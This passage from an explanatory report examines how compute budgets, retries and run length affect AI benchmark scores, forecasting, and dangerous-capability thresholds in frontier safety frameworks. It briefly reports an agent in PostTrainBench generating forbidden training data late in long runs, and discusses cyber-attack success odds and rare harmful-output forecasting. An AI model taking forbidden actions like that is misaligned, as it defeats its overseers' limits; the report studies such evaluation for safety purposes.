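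| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

The scores are for each benchmark's full budget. Splitting the budget helped most where the model only had to answer a question. On the other three benchmarks, where the model had to work through a problem with tools, ten runs did better only when each had a large budget.

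A language model graded the two question-answering benchmarks, so some of their gains could come from grading errors. This is unlikely on Humanity's Last Exam, where the grader accepted about 0.05% of wrong answers, which could add at most half a percentage point over ten attempts. The HealthBench gain is more doubtful because the grader was noisy and the score takes the best of ten runs, which tends to be one that the grader overrated. McFadyen and colleagues argue that errors in both directions cancel out over many submissions, but that applies to an average, not to the best of ten. Part of the 28-point gain may therefore come from grading errors.

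On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget into shorter runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long run than with ten short ones, and so did Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that newer models make better use of a long run. Newer models also have less room to gain because they leave fewer tasks unsolved. The trend is tentative, since it rests on only six models and, for FrontierMath, twelve problems. If it holds, counting parallel retries will raise older models' scores more than newer models' and make progress look slower than it is.

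### Paying for the choice as well as the attempts

The October 2026 paper *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* also shows how much retries help when there is no oracle and choosing between answers costs money. Five cheap models attempted 350 tasks: 60 competition maths problems, 100 programming problems, 160 workflows in simulated apps, and 30 jobs in a computer terminal. Each model first made one ordinary attempt at each task, then tried the same tasks under three other protocols with two or four times the token allowance.

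On maths and programming, the smaller parallel protocol generates two answers and keeps one by a fixed rule. For programs, it keeps the one that passes more of the example tests published with the problem. The larger protocol generates three answers and asks the same model to choose. In the revision protocol, which only two of the models ran, the model criticises its answer and may then rewrite it.

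Agents can't try a workflow three times and keep the best result, because actions such as sending a message change the environment. The parallel protocols therefore have the agent draft two or four plans, choose one and carry it out. In the revision protocol, the agent reviews its progress every two steps. The table shows the average change from a single attempt, in percentage points.

| Tasks | Parallel, twice the allowance | Parallel, four times | Revision, four times |
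|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +0.7 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Programming | +6.2 | −8.6 | −0.5 |
| App workflows | −4.2 | −4.6 | −7.2 |
| Terminal jobs | 0.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 |

The loss of 8.6 points in programming came mostly from the choosing stage. GLM-5 wrote at least one correct program for 88 of the 100 problems but submitted a correct one for only 55, usually because the choosing stage returned no valid choice. Submitting the first available program whenever this happened made another 61 of the five models' 500 submissions correct, turning the loss into a gain of 3.6 points. The larger rise mentioned earlier, from 376 to 453, came from choosing by the published example tests. Always picking a correct program when there was one would have reached only 457. On maths, which has no such tests, the model's own choice did barely better than a majority vote, with 186 correct submissions against 182.

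Revision has a different weakness, because a model can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. If it starts with an accuracy of $p$, corrects a fraction $r$ of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction $d$ of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,d$$

A model that corrects 20% of its wrong answers and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones gains 7.5 percentage points if it starts at 50% accuracy, but loses 2.5 points if it starts at 90%.

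The agent results are harder to interpret. MiniMax M2.5 failed at some stage of the parallel protocols on 159 of 160 workflows, often before it had carried out any plan, so its score is weak evidence of whether comparing plans is useful. The results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are clearer on self-review, which cut its completed workflows from 78 to 55.

Retries also seldom made a cheap model a good substitute for a strong one. A single attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 of the 60 maths problems at about $0.10 each. The best cheap configuration solved 52 at about $0.18 each, or half that at off-peak rates. In programming, Flash solved 99 of 100 problems on its first attempt for about a cent each, so retries could add almost nothing.

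### How exams treat repeated attempts

Human examiners have long had to decide how much credit to give for lucky guesses and second tries. One method is to subtract marks for wrong answers. On a test where every question has $C$ options, a taker with $R$ right answers and $W$ wrong ones scores

$$R - \frac{W}{C-1}$$

Until 2016, the SAT, the American college admissions test, deducted a quarter of a point for each wrong answer on multiple-choice questions with five options. Someone who guessed blindly on 100 such questions would get about 20 right and 80 wrong, for a score of about zero.

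Pass@k has no such correction. A model that guesses at random eight times on a question with four options has a 90% chance of picking the right answer at least once. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves purely multiple-choice benchmarks out of its pass@k results for this reason, and McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam so that models couldn't succeed by guessing.

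Answer-until-correct tests are closer to oracle feedback. The student keeps choosing until a scratch card or computer shows that the choice is right, and earns fewer marks the more tries it takes. On a question with four options, the marks might be three, two, one and zero. Everyone finds the right answer eventually, so only the number of tries separates the students. An AI evaluator who reports only that a model eventually succeeded leaves out this information.

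Candidates who fail a licensing exam can retake it, but they usually face new questions and a waiting period, and often a limit on attempts. The US medical licensing exam allows four attempts at each step. A candidate with a 20% chance of passing each time would have a 59% chance of passing within four attempts, so such rules limit the effect of luck without removing it.

These candidates must pass a whole exam in one sitting. Pass@k gives credit for each task separately, as if an exam board took the best answer to each question from ten sittings and marked them as one paper. Some American colleges do something similar with the SAT, but they combine an applicant's best section scores from different dates rather than the best answers to individual questions.

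### When a retry should count

The case for counting retries is that a single attempt can fail to show what a model can do. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) uses pass@8 because it shows whether a correct line of reasoning exists among the model's likely outputs, even if it isn't the most likely one. This fits the view that capability is what a model can do with ample resources.

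The argument goes too far, though, if attempts are unlimited. Brown and colleagues point out that any model that gives every possible text some probability will then solve every problem. So would a program that typed random characters, because success would depend entirely on the oracle to select the correct answer. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that many attempts let flawed reasoning reach right answers by chance. It recommends values of $k$ between 2 and 32, but any such cutoff is a convention, like the size of a token budget.

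*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes reporting the share of tasks that a model solves with at least a given probability. Suppose one model solves every task 20% of the time, while another solves half the tasks 80% of the time and never solves the rest. The first leads by 89% to 50% on pass@10, the share of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts. But if a task counts only when the model solves it at least half the time, the first scores zero and the second 50%. The first model might be preferable for someone with a reliable way to check answers, but anyone who will use whatever answer comes back should prefer the second.

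The most useful test is whether the person using the model would have the same help choosing among its attempts as the evaluator did. A mathematician with a proof checker would, so it is fair to credit the model with a proof that the checker accepts, even after rejecting a thousand others, as long as the evaluator counts the compute used on all the attempts. A person who solves a problem on the tenth try can usually solve it again at once, but *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) notes that a model has to repeat the search for every query unless further training makes the answer more likely on the first attempt.

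A model that retries until its code runs without crashing may still end up with a program that does the wrong thing. Benchmarks check for this with hidden tests, which a programmer facing a new bug usually doesn't have. These tests can also be unreliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, had tests that gave inconsistent results. A fairer evaluation would let the model retry against the tests its user would have, then score one final program on the hidden tests.

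For medical or legal advice, users often can't tell a good answer from a confident bad one, so only the answer the model finally gives should count. Coverage is still worth reporting because it suggests how well the model could do with a better way of choosing among its answers. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) recommends measuring coverage, the accuracy of the choice and the accuracy of the returned answer separately, which would show readers whether a low score comes from poor answers or from choosing badly among them.

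Retries should also count for less when a wrong attempt does damage. Suppose an attacker's agent has a 10% chance of breaking into a network on each attempt and a 20% chance of triggering an alarm that locks it out. By the formula for false passes, with $q$ as the chance of a lockout, the agent gets in only a third of the time, even with an unlimited budget. In a test without alarms, its chance of success would be close to 100%. An evaluator should therefore end a run when the agent triggers an alarm if the goal is to measure success against defended networks, and use the higher figure for networks that nobody is watching.

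## Can cheap runs predict expensive ones?

Measuring a curve that is still rising at 50 million tokens is expensive, even at AISI's average of about $10 a run. Jorgensen and colleagues describe an evaluation with five runs on each of 107 tasks, each with a 50-million-token budget. At $10 a run, that would cost about $5,350 for one model. If costs rose in proportion to the budget, the same evaluation at a billion tokens would cost about $107,000, and the evaluator would have to pay again for every new model or scaffold. Costs also vary a lot between tasks. According to AISI, Irregular's 1,000-turn runs ranged from under $1 on easier tasks to nearly $100 on a few hard ones.

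Evaluators could save much of this compute if results at low budgets predicted results at high ones. AISI is developing methods for this, but it still lists as an open question whether lower-budget runs are good enough.

### Extending the line

The simplest forecast relies on AISI's finding that success on cyber tasks rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the budget:

$$S(t) = a + b\,\log_2 t$$

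Here $t$ is the budget in millions of tokens, $a$ is the success rate at 1 million, and $b$ is the number of percentage points gained with each doubling. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of runs at 1 million tokens and 16% at 4 million. It gains 3 points per doubling, so the forecast for 64 million is 28%.

Small errors grow quickly along such a line. If the true rate at 4 million is 13% or 19%, the forecast becomes 19% or 37%. An error of 3 points is common, since it is about one standard error for 150 runs.

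The line may also bend at larger budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* compares four agents with repeated fresh starts, using budgets of up to 100 million tokens. The best of $n$ fresh attempts beats the best of $m$ others with probability $n/(n+m)$, because each attempt is equally likely to be the best overall. On the Elo scale, those odds correspond to $400\log_{10}(n/m)$ points, so ten times as many fresh starts always gain 400 points. Several of the agents gained faster than that at small budgets, but in the pooled results all four were gaining more slowly by the largest budgets. A line fitted to the early part of these curves would have overestimated the agents' ratings at the largest budgets.

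Jorgensen and colleagues, who model each task separately, report that 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens are enough to distinguish successive model generations. Those runs use at most 20 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the full evaluation's budget. But ranking two models is easier than predicting what either would score at 50 million tokens, and the researchers also found it hard to predict which tasks a new model will solve for the first time.

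Forecasting a single run is harder still. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models the first fifth of a machine learning training run and asked them to predict the rest. On smooth curves, the best model's error was about 66% lower than that of a forecast of no change. When they tried the same kind of forecast on the progress of AI research agents, predictions for a single run were no better than repeating the last score. Looking at runs on the same task together did help to rank tasks by how much improvement was still to come, with a rank correlation of 0.72. An evaluator might therefore use short runs to decide which tasks to run for longer.

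### Predicting many attempts from a few

Forecasts of repeated attempts have a better record, partly because researchers can check them cheaply. A common method fits a power law to the success rate after $k$ attempts:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx C\,k^{a}$$

A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so one way to predict pass@$k$ at large $k$ is to fit a line to the results at small $k$ and extend it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows why this often fails. The points on the line all come from the same few samples, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. The curve may also follow a power law only at large $k$, if at all.

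Suppose that on each attempt, a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem in one half of a benchmark and a 0.1% chance of solving each problem in the other half. A power law fitted to the first ten attempts predicts that the model will solve about 170% of the problems within 100 attempts, but the true figure is 55%.

Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how success rates vary across problems. They assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The forecast is then

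$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\mathrm{B}(\alpha,\beta+k)}{\mathrm{B}(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where $\mathrm{B}$ is the beta function. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=9$, for example, the model solves 10% of problems in one attempt, 53% in ten and 92% in a hundred.

The difficult part is telling hard problems from impossible ones. A model with a 1% chance per attempt fails ten times in a row 90% of the time, so ten failures hardly distinguish it from a model with no chance. Over 1,000 attempts, however, the first model will almost certainly succeed at least once. Kazdan and colleagues therefore spend most of their samples on the problems with the fewest successes.

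In tests on records of 10,000 real attempts per problem, covering programming, maths and attempts to make models misbehave, the method's forecasts were more accurate than those of the power law or an earlier method. The power law's forecasts sometimes exceeded 100%, and the earlier method's tended to be too low. However, the new method requires every attempt to have the same chance of success, so it doesn't apply to agents that learn from earlier failures, and allowing that learning is much of the reason for a long run.

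Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address a related safety problem. A developer may test 1,000 prompts before release, while users later send millions. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability $p$ that each test prompt produces a harmful answer, then look at how the riskiest prompts get worse as the sample grows. If $Q(n)$ is the value of $p$ that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, they predict that

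$$-\ln Q(n) \approx A\,n^{-c}$$

for large $n$, where $A$ and $c$ come from the ten riskiest prompts tested. Suppose the one-in-100 prompt produces harm 0.01% of the time and the one-in-1,000 prompt 1% of the time. The logarithm has halved, so it should halve again with each further factor of ten. The forecast is 10% for the one-in-10,000 prompt and 32% for the one-in-100,000 prompt.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true probability. That is useful as a warning but rather imprecise as a measurement. Across their wider tests of the worst prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution did so 72% of the time. They did not test the method on users whose prompts differ from the developer's, as an adaptive attacker's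 would.

In most of the misuse tests, they could also calculate the probability of a particular harmful sentence directly from the model's output probabilities, even when it was tiny. Evaluators of agents usually lack this advantage, because a failed run gives them only a score of zero, not an estimate of how likely success was.

### Runs that the budget cuts off

A run that reaches its cap without an answer is an incomplete observation. The evaluator knows that the model needs more than, say, 5 million tokens, but not how many more or whether it would ever succeed. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. Statisticians call such observations right-censored, and the standard way to include them is the Kaplan–Meier estimator:

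$$\hat F(t) = 1-\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

$\hat F(t)$ is the estimated chance of success within $t$ tokens. At each token count $t_i$ where a success occurs, $d_i$ is the number of runs that succeed and $n_i$ is the number still running just before $t_i$.

Suppose an evaluator wants the success rate at 20 million tokens but lacks the compute for ten runs of that length. The evaluator caps five runs at 5 million tokens and five at 20 million. Three of the ten succeed within 5 million tokens, and three others stop at the lower cap. The remaining four continue, and two succeed, at 8 and 15 million tokens.

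Counting every cut-off run as a failure gives five successes in ten, or 50%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{9}{10}\cdot\tfrac{8}{9}\cdot\tfrac{7}{8}\right)\cdot\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} = 65\%$$

The extra 15 points come from the three runs that stopped at 5 million. Half of the runs that continued past that point succeeded, so the estimator counts the three together as 1.5 successes.

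The usual ways of scoring unreached exam items have close equivalents here. Marking blanks wrong corresponds to counting the three runs stopped at 5 million as failures, which gives 50%. Ignoring blanks corresponds to dropping those runs, which gives five out of seven, or 71%. This is too high because all the dropped runs had reached 5 million without succeeding. Kaplan–Meier is closest to estimating how the unreached items would have gone, but its evidence is better because it comes from other runs of the same model under the same conditions, whereas the exam method relies on differences between people.

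The estimator gives no figure for budgets beyond the longest run, though. If all ten runs had stopped at 5 million tokens, it would have given 30% at that budget, the same as counting cut-off runs as failures, and nothing for 20 million. To estimate success at larger budgets, the evaluator has to assume a shape for the rest of the curve.

Runs that end with a wrong answer need separate treatment, because they can't succeed later. If two of the three runs stopped at 5 million had submitted wrong answers, the estimate would fall from 65% to 55%. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for robots, similarly distinguishes a robot that runs out of time from one that fails for good.

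Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, model the two kinds of ending together. At each token count, an unfinished response has one rate of finishing correctly, $h_1$, and another of finishing incorrectly, $h_2$. If $S(u)$ is the chance that the response is still unfinished after $u$ tokens, the chance of a correct answer within $t$ tokens is

$$F_1(t)=\int_0^t S(u)\,h_1(u)\,du$$

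They fitted the model to ten attempts at maths questions by each of ten language models, with a cap of 4,096 tokens. For all ten language models, the rate of correct answers rose early and then fell, so a response still unfinished late on was less likely to be about to succeed. An evaluator who projected the early rate forward would be too optimistic.

When the better models failed, they had usually run out of tokens, while the weaker ones had usually given a wrong answer. Counting unfinished responses as wrong may therefore understate the better models' ability more than the weaker models', although the best model rarely reached the token limit.

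Jiang and colleagues also checked predictions on 1,387 questions not used for fitting. Putting the predicted success rates directly into the pass@k formula gave an average pass@10 of 90% at 512 tokens, but the true figure was 51%. A correction based on the beta distribution brought the prediction to 52%. These forecasts extend to new questions but not to larger budgets, because the model covers only budgets up to the cap.

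All such methods need the cut-off to be unrelated to how the run was going. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) accepts a step limit that the evaluator set in advance, but excludes runs that stopped for reasons related to the agent's behaviour. By that standard, the runs that McFadyen and colleagues ended for repetitive answers shouldn't count as censored, because repetition is a sign that the model was stuck.

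*TokenCast* (2026) forecasts an agent's token use during a run. In a replay of recorded runs, it completed as many as a fixed budget did while using 21.3% fewer tokens. But if the evaluator saves money by stopping the runs that look most expensive, the remaining runs no longer represent the ones stopped. Assigning long and short caps at random avoids this problem.

The most direct way to check whether a limit affected a run's result is to continue the run or repeat it without the limit. In *Agent in a Bottle*, 21 of 60 runs hit a limit of 5 million tokens. Repeating all 21 without the limit improved some agents' results substantially, but for most agents it didn't close the gap between what they could do themselves and what their programs could do. The limit therefore explained some of the poor results, but not all of them.

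### Choosing where to stop

AISI hasn't yet published an exact rule for finding its "minimum informative budget", beyond which a model's reach stops growing. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) defines a similar threshold as the smallest budget at which a model achieves at least 95% of its uncapped accuracy and continues to do so at every larger budget. On two sets of maths problems, this was 256 tokens, the smallest budget tested. No budget met the definition on the harder AIME problems, because some responses never settled on an answer.

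The definition is awkward to apply because the evaluator must know the uncapped accuracy before finding the smallest sufficient budget. A sensible compromise is to find that budget with long runs on a sample of tasks, then use it for the others. Evaluators would need to recheck it for each new model, since newer models can often use more tokens.

Irregular's rule, to choose the cap with the lowest cost per success, doesn't require a plateau. These invented figures are for 100 runs of one model on one task:

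| Cap (tokens) | Successes | Total tokens used | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 10 | 480 million | 48 million |
| 10 million | 30 | 880 million | 29 million |
| 20 million | 45 | 1,500 million | 33 million |
| 50 million | 50 | 3,100 million | 62 million |

The number of tokens used per success is lowest with a cap of 10 million tokens per run. Raising the cap to 20 million adds 15 successes but uses another 620 million tokens, or 41 million per added success, while new runs capped at 10 million would use 29 million per success. In general, a run is worth continuing as long as reaching the next success that way takes fewer tokens than starting again. AISI and Irregular both found a similar dip in tokens per success on their difficult tasks.

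*When Agents Slow Down* applies the same reasoning to tasks with no fixed right answer. It continues a run until the agent is improving no faster than it would by starting over, and uses that point to decide how many sessions to split the budget into. On a shape-packing problem with a budget of 100 million tokens, this rule gave three sessions, which scored 264 Elo points more than one long session and 355 more than ten short ones.

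These rules can stop a safety test too soon. The cheapest cap in the table misses 20 of the 50 successes. On a task like The Last Ones, where no run succeeds below 30 million tokens, the cost per success is infinite until the evaluator has paid for long runs.

### What short runs can't reveal

Such tasks are the hardest to forecast. Suppose the tokens a model needs for a task nearly always fall within a factor of three of 30 million. The model then has an even chance of finishing with a budget of 30 million tokens and almost no chance with 1 million, so a thousand 1-million-token runs would look the same as those of a model that could never do the task. Partial scores can help, because an evaluator who counts the steps completed on The Last Ones can see progress long before a model finishes. But the model may still get stuck on a later step that needs a skill the earlier ones didn't.

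Low-budget runs can hide a plateau equally well. If a score rises by 10 points per doubling up to 8 million tokens, those results don't show whether the remaining tasks need more tokens or knowledge the model lacks. Anyone who extends the straight line is assuming that those tasks need more tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues warn that turn caps and timeouts can make performance appear to plateau. Extending such a curve would build the scaffold's limit into the forecast for the model. Short runs can also hide a weakness in the scaffold. A run that ends before the first context compaction doesn't test how well the model works after compaction has removed details from its context.

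Some behaviour appears only in long runs. In PostTrainBench, an agent generated forbidden training data only after hours of work. Short runs of the same agent might have contained no violations, and a forecast based on them would then have put the risk close to zero.

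## Do dangerous-capability thresholds mean anything without a budget?

AI developers use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. A threshold usually describes something dangerous that a model can do, such as breaking into well-defended computers without human help. "Can" might mean that the model succeeds with some compute budget that somebody could afford, with the budget the evaluator used, or with a particular attacker's budget. The same model can cross the threshold under one of these readings but not another.

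In a hypothetical example from AISI, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. If a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model that succeeds at least 20% of the time, an evaluator using the larger budget would conclude that this model needs them, and one using the smaller budget would conclude that it doesn't, even if both ran their tests correctly.

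A threshold that specified "50 million tokens" would still be ambiguous, because an attacker could use them for 25 short runs instead of one long one. If each short run has an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of the 25 succeeds 72% of the time, compared with 30% for the long run. But the extra runs would help little if the 5% is an average over a few easy tasks and many impossible ones. A clear threshold therefore also has to specify how many attempts count and on which tasks.

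### Writing a budget into a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of dangerous ability (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and has two levels of threshold, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for the Critical level in cybersecurity, neither of which mentions tokens, dollars, hours or attempts. A model meets the first if it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits of every severity level, with no human intervention. A model also reaches the Critical level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

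OpenAI decided that Astra met the threshold, making it the first model the company has placed at this level. One test used 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, all disclosed recently enough that Astra was unlikely to have seen them in training. Astra managed to run its own code far more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it used far fewer output tokens. In tests led by experts, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file.

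The missing budget matters little for Astra, because it succeeded. It matters more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not placed at the Critical level. If Sol could write some of the same exploits with many more tokens, its classification might depend on how many tokens the evaluators allowed, and the wording of the threshold gives no guidance on how many to allow.

Here is one way to rewrite the condition about exploits, with invented numbers:

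> The model meets the threshold if it writes a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw in at least 10 of 20 hardened systems chosen by an outside panel. It gets five independent runs at each system and needs to succeed in only one. Each run may use up to $10,000 of tokens and compute at December 1, 2026 prices. The scaffold lets the model run code and compacts its context. The model gets no human help and no feedback except what the target system returns.

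This version specifies a success rate, a budget, a protocol and a date. It omits the severity levels, which would need a separate rule. The protocol forbids oracle feedback but lets the model see a program crash, as a real attacker would. A full test would cost up to $1 million, while an attacker interested in only one of the systems would spend at most $50,000.

The number of runs strongly affects whether a model meets the threshold. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of success per run on every system. With five runs per system, it has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once on any given system and about a 27% chance of meeting the threshold. With ten runs, these figures rise to 65% and about 95%. A developer could therefore move this model from probably below the threshold to almost certainly above it by changing the number of runs, which the original wording doesn't specify.

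### What the frameworks and the EU rules require

The published frameworks mostly leave such details to the people who run the tests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, notes that the framework doesn't discuss the details of capability evaluations. It adds that the High level triggers specific security controls and safeguards, but that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to the Critical level.

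One of OpenAI's thresholds, the High level for AI self-improvement, implies a compute budget because it depends on a model's impact across all of OpenAI's researchers, who share a limited amount of compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, explains that if a model needs 100 times as much inference compute per task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. A model that greatly speeds up one researcher's work using an enormous amount of compute might therefore not meet this threshold, though it could meet one based only on what the model can do.

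METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies. Seven of the policies, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (the Responsible Scaling Policy), have provisions on capability elicitation. A commitment to elicitation is useful because it gives outsiders grounds to object if the evaluator used a poor scaffold or stopped too soon. But two companies could both keep that commitment even if one used 2 million tokens per run and the other used 100 million.

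Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, added another kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains. The company's risk assessments build on "early-warning evaluations" and end with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). An early-warning test should detect danger before a model becomes dangerous, so it is particularly sensitive to the compute budget. If evaluators use less compute than users will, the warning may come late or not at all.

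The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet the requirements of the EU AI Act. According to Ord, it requires them to account for inference compute. This is more specific than a general promise of good elicitation, because developers must consider what a model can do after long reasoning as well as its immediate answers, but it doesn't settle how much compute is enough.

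OpenAI's framework is also due to change. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company would revise it to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. Those plans concern safeguards more than how to measure a model's abilities, so they wouldn't by themselves add a budget to the thresholds.

A developer could publish the limits it used in testing without changing its thresholds. AISI asks evaluators to report their token counts, turn limits, cost caps and time constraints, so that readers can tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a tightly limited test. Some organisations already do this, but not consistently, and McFadyen and colleagues found that most published scores are reported without a token budget.

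### When a product uses more compute than the test did

Noam Brown proposes updating preparedness frameworks to account for "realistic high-compute use". The limit to realistic use matters because no evaluator can test a model at every possible budget, and almost nobody will spend a billion dollars on one task. But if a company sells a mode that uses 50 times the normal compute, using that mode is realistic. Brown also proposes plotting performance against compute, which would show whether the extra compute makes a dangerous difference.

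Google released Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3 that uses much more compute on each answer, without a separate risk evaluation. The dispute over Deep Think was about whether a high-compute product needs one.

A new product that runs a model with more compute may need a separate evaluation, because it might cross a threshold that the ordinary version doesn't, even if the model's weights are unchanged. A developer could reply that it had already tested the underlying model, and that testing every setting of every product would never end. That reply works if the earlier tests gave the model at least as much compute as the new product does, and let the model use it in a similar way.

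The phrase "in a similar way" matters because the same compute can give different results depending on how it is used, as McFadyen and colleagues found when they compared one long run with ten short ones. A developer who has tested one long run therefore can't assume that a product built on parallel attempts will perform the same, though such a product would also need a way to choose the right answer.

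A sensible rule would be for developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever a product exceeds the largest compute budget in the original evaluation or uses its compute in a new way. Most product launches would not require new tests under this rule. To apply it, a developer must have recorded the original budget, and outsiders can check compliance only if the developer published that budget.

### Whose budget, and at what prices?

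If a threshold is meant to keep a dangerous ability away from certain people, the most relevant budget is what those people could spend. An evaluator could choose a few types of attacker, estimate what each might spend on one target, and read the model's chance of success off its capability curve. These figures are invented:

| Attacker | Budget for one target | Chance of success today | Chance after prices fall tenfold |
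|---|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | $100 | 0% | 1% |
| Criminal group | $10,000 | 5% | 25% |
| State agency | $1 million | 40% | 50% |

With a threshold of 20%, the model is already dangerous in the hands of a state agency but not a criminal group. A developer might reasonably decide to protect the model from theft by states first and add safeguards against amateurs and criminals later. A developer given only a single verdict of "above" or "below" would not see that option.

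It is hard to estimate what attackers would spend, because it depends on more than their wealth. A criminal group that doesn't care which company it robs might try a hundred networks for $100 each and break into the worst defended one. An attacker might also steal someone else's account and pay nothing. So evaluators should probably treat an attacker's apparent budget as a low estimate.

Ord shows that the need for inference compute affects stolen and openly released models in opposite ways. If a model needs a lot of compute for every task, stealing it is less attractive to someone who wants to run it at large scale, because they would still have to pay for the compute. But someone who wants help with only a few tasks, such as getting information on biological weapons, can afford to spend heavily on each, so inference scaling increases the number of models that are good enough for them. A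 threshold for this kind of misuse should therefore use a large budget per task, even if ordinary customers would never spend that much.

The last column of the table shows why a finding of "below threshold" can stop being true. After prices fall tenfold, the criminal group's $10,000 buys what $100,000 buys today, and the model crosses the 20% line for that group even though the model hasn't changed.

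An evaluator can delay this by testing at more than the attacker's current budget. Suppose the model stays below the threshold at $M$ times that budget, and prices fall by a factor of $r$ each year. If nothing else changes, the finding holds for at least

$$T = \frac{\ln M}{\ln r}$$

years. Testing at ten times the budget gives about 20 months if prices fall fourfold a year, and 12 months if they fall tenfold.

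Ord's earlier essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), uses a rate of about four, from a 2024 Epoch AI estimate. That estimate is for the fall in the cost of training a model at the level of GPT-4, so it is only a rough guide to how quickly the cost of running one might fall. It also includes gains from better algorithms. Some of those gains arrive only with new models, which developers should test separately anyway. For a model already released, the relevant changes are cheaper tokens and better scaffolds. A scaffold that halves the tokens a task needs has the same effect as halving the price, and it can appear suddenly.

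A "below threshold" finding can become outdated even if the limit is set in tokens, because falling prices let more people afford to use more tokens than the limit. Evaluators could give each finding a review date, and review it sooner if prices drop sharply or someone publishes a much better scaffold.

### Rules based on training compute

Some laws initially select which models to regulate by how much compute was used to train them, which lets regulators apply the threshold without testing the models. The EU AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) pose a systemic risk. California's AI safety law and a US executive order, since rescinded, both set the threshold at $10^{26}$ FLOP.

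Ord argues that inference scaling weakens these rules because a model below the line can make up for its smaller training run by thinking for longer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a rule of thumb, in which each tenfold increase counts as one order of magnitude:

$$\text{effective orders of magnitude} = \text{training} + 0.7 \times \text{extra inference}$$

With 10,000 times the usual inference compute, a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP, a tenth of the EU limit, would perform like one trained with $10^{24+2.8}$, or nearly $10^{27}$ FLOP. It would need only about 27 times the usual inference compute to match a model at the EU limit, and about 720 times to match one at the California limit.

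The estimate is sensitive to the figure of 0.7. The research Ord relies on suggests that ten times as much inference is often worth between about 3 and 10 times as much training. Over four orders of magnitude, that range puts the estimate between $10^{26}$ and $10^{28}$.

The trade-off also can't hold for every model and task. Ord acknowledges that inference scaling often reaches plateaus, though better methods keep pushing them further out. For example, OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. In the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, older models tended to gain less from large budgets than newer ones. If models with small training runs also stop benefiting from extra compute sooner, a constant of 0.7 makes them look more capable than they are. Stroebl and colleagues' work on false passes also suggests that retries can't always raise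 a weak model to the level of a strong one.

Ord's position seems to have softened between the two papers. The February 2025 essay warns that inference scaling threatens to "break this entire approach". The October report describes it as a complication and adds that the most capable models will probably still be those with a lot of training compute, because they benefit from inference scaling too. The later position fits the evidence better. A training-compute threshold is still useful for finding most of the models that need testing, but it is a much weaker reason not to test the others, especially if someone is willing to spend 100,000 times the usual compute on a few important tasks.

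One possible fix is a lower training threshold, perhaps $10^{24}$ FLOP, for models given extra training to use long reasoning well. Ord considers this workable but more complicated, and it would blur the clear cutoff that made the original rule attractive.

Another option is to count inference compute directly. Ord argues against this because current rules regulate dangerous objects, while a rule based on inference would regulate dangerous uses of objects. The same model would fall under the rule when one customer used it but not when another did.

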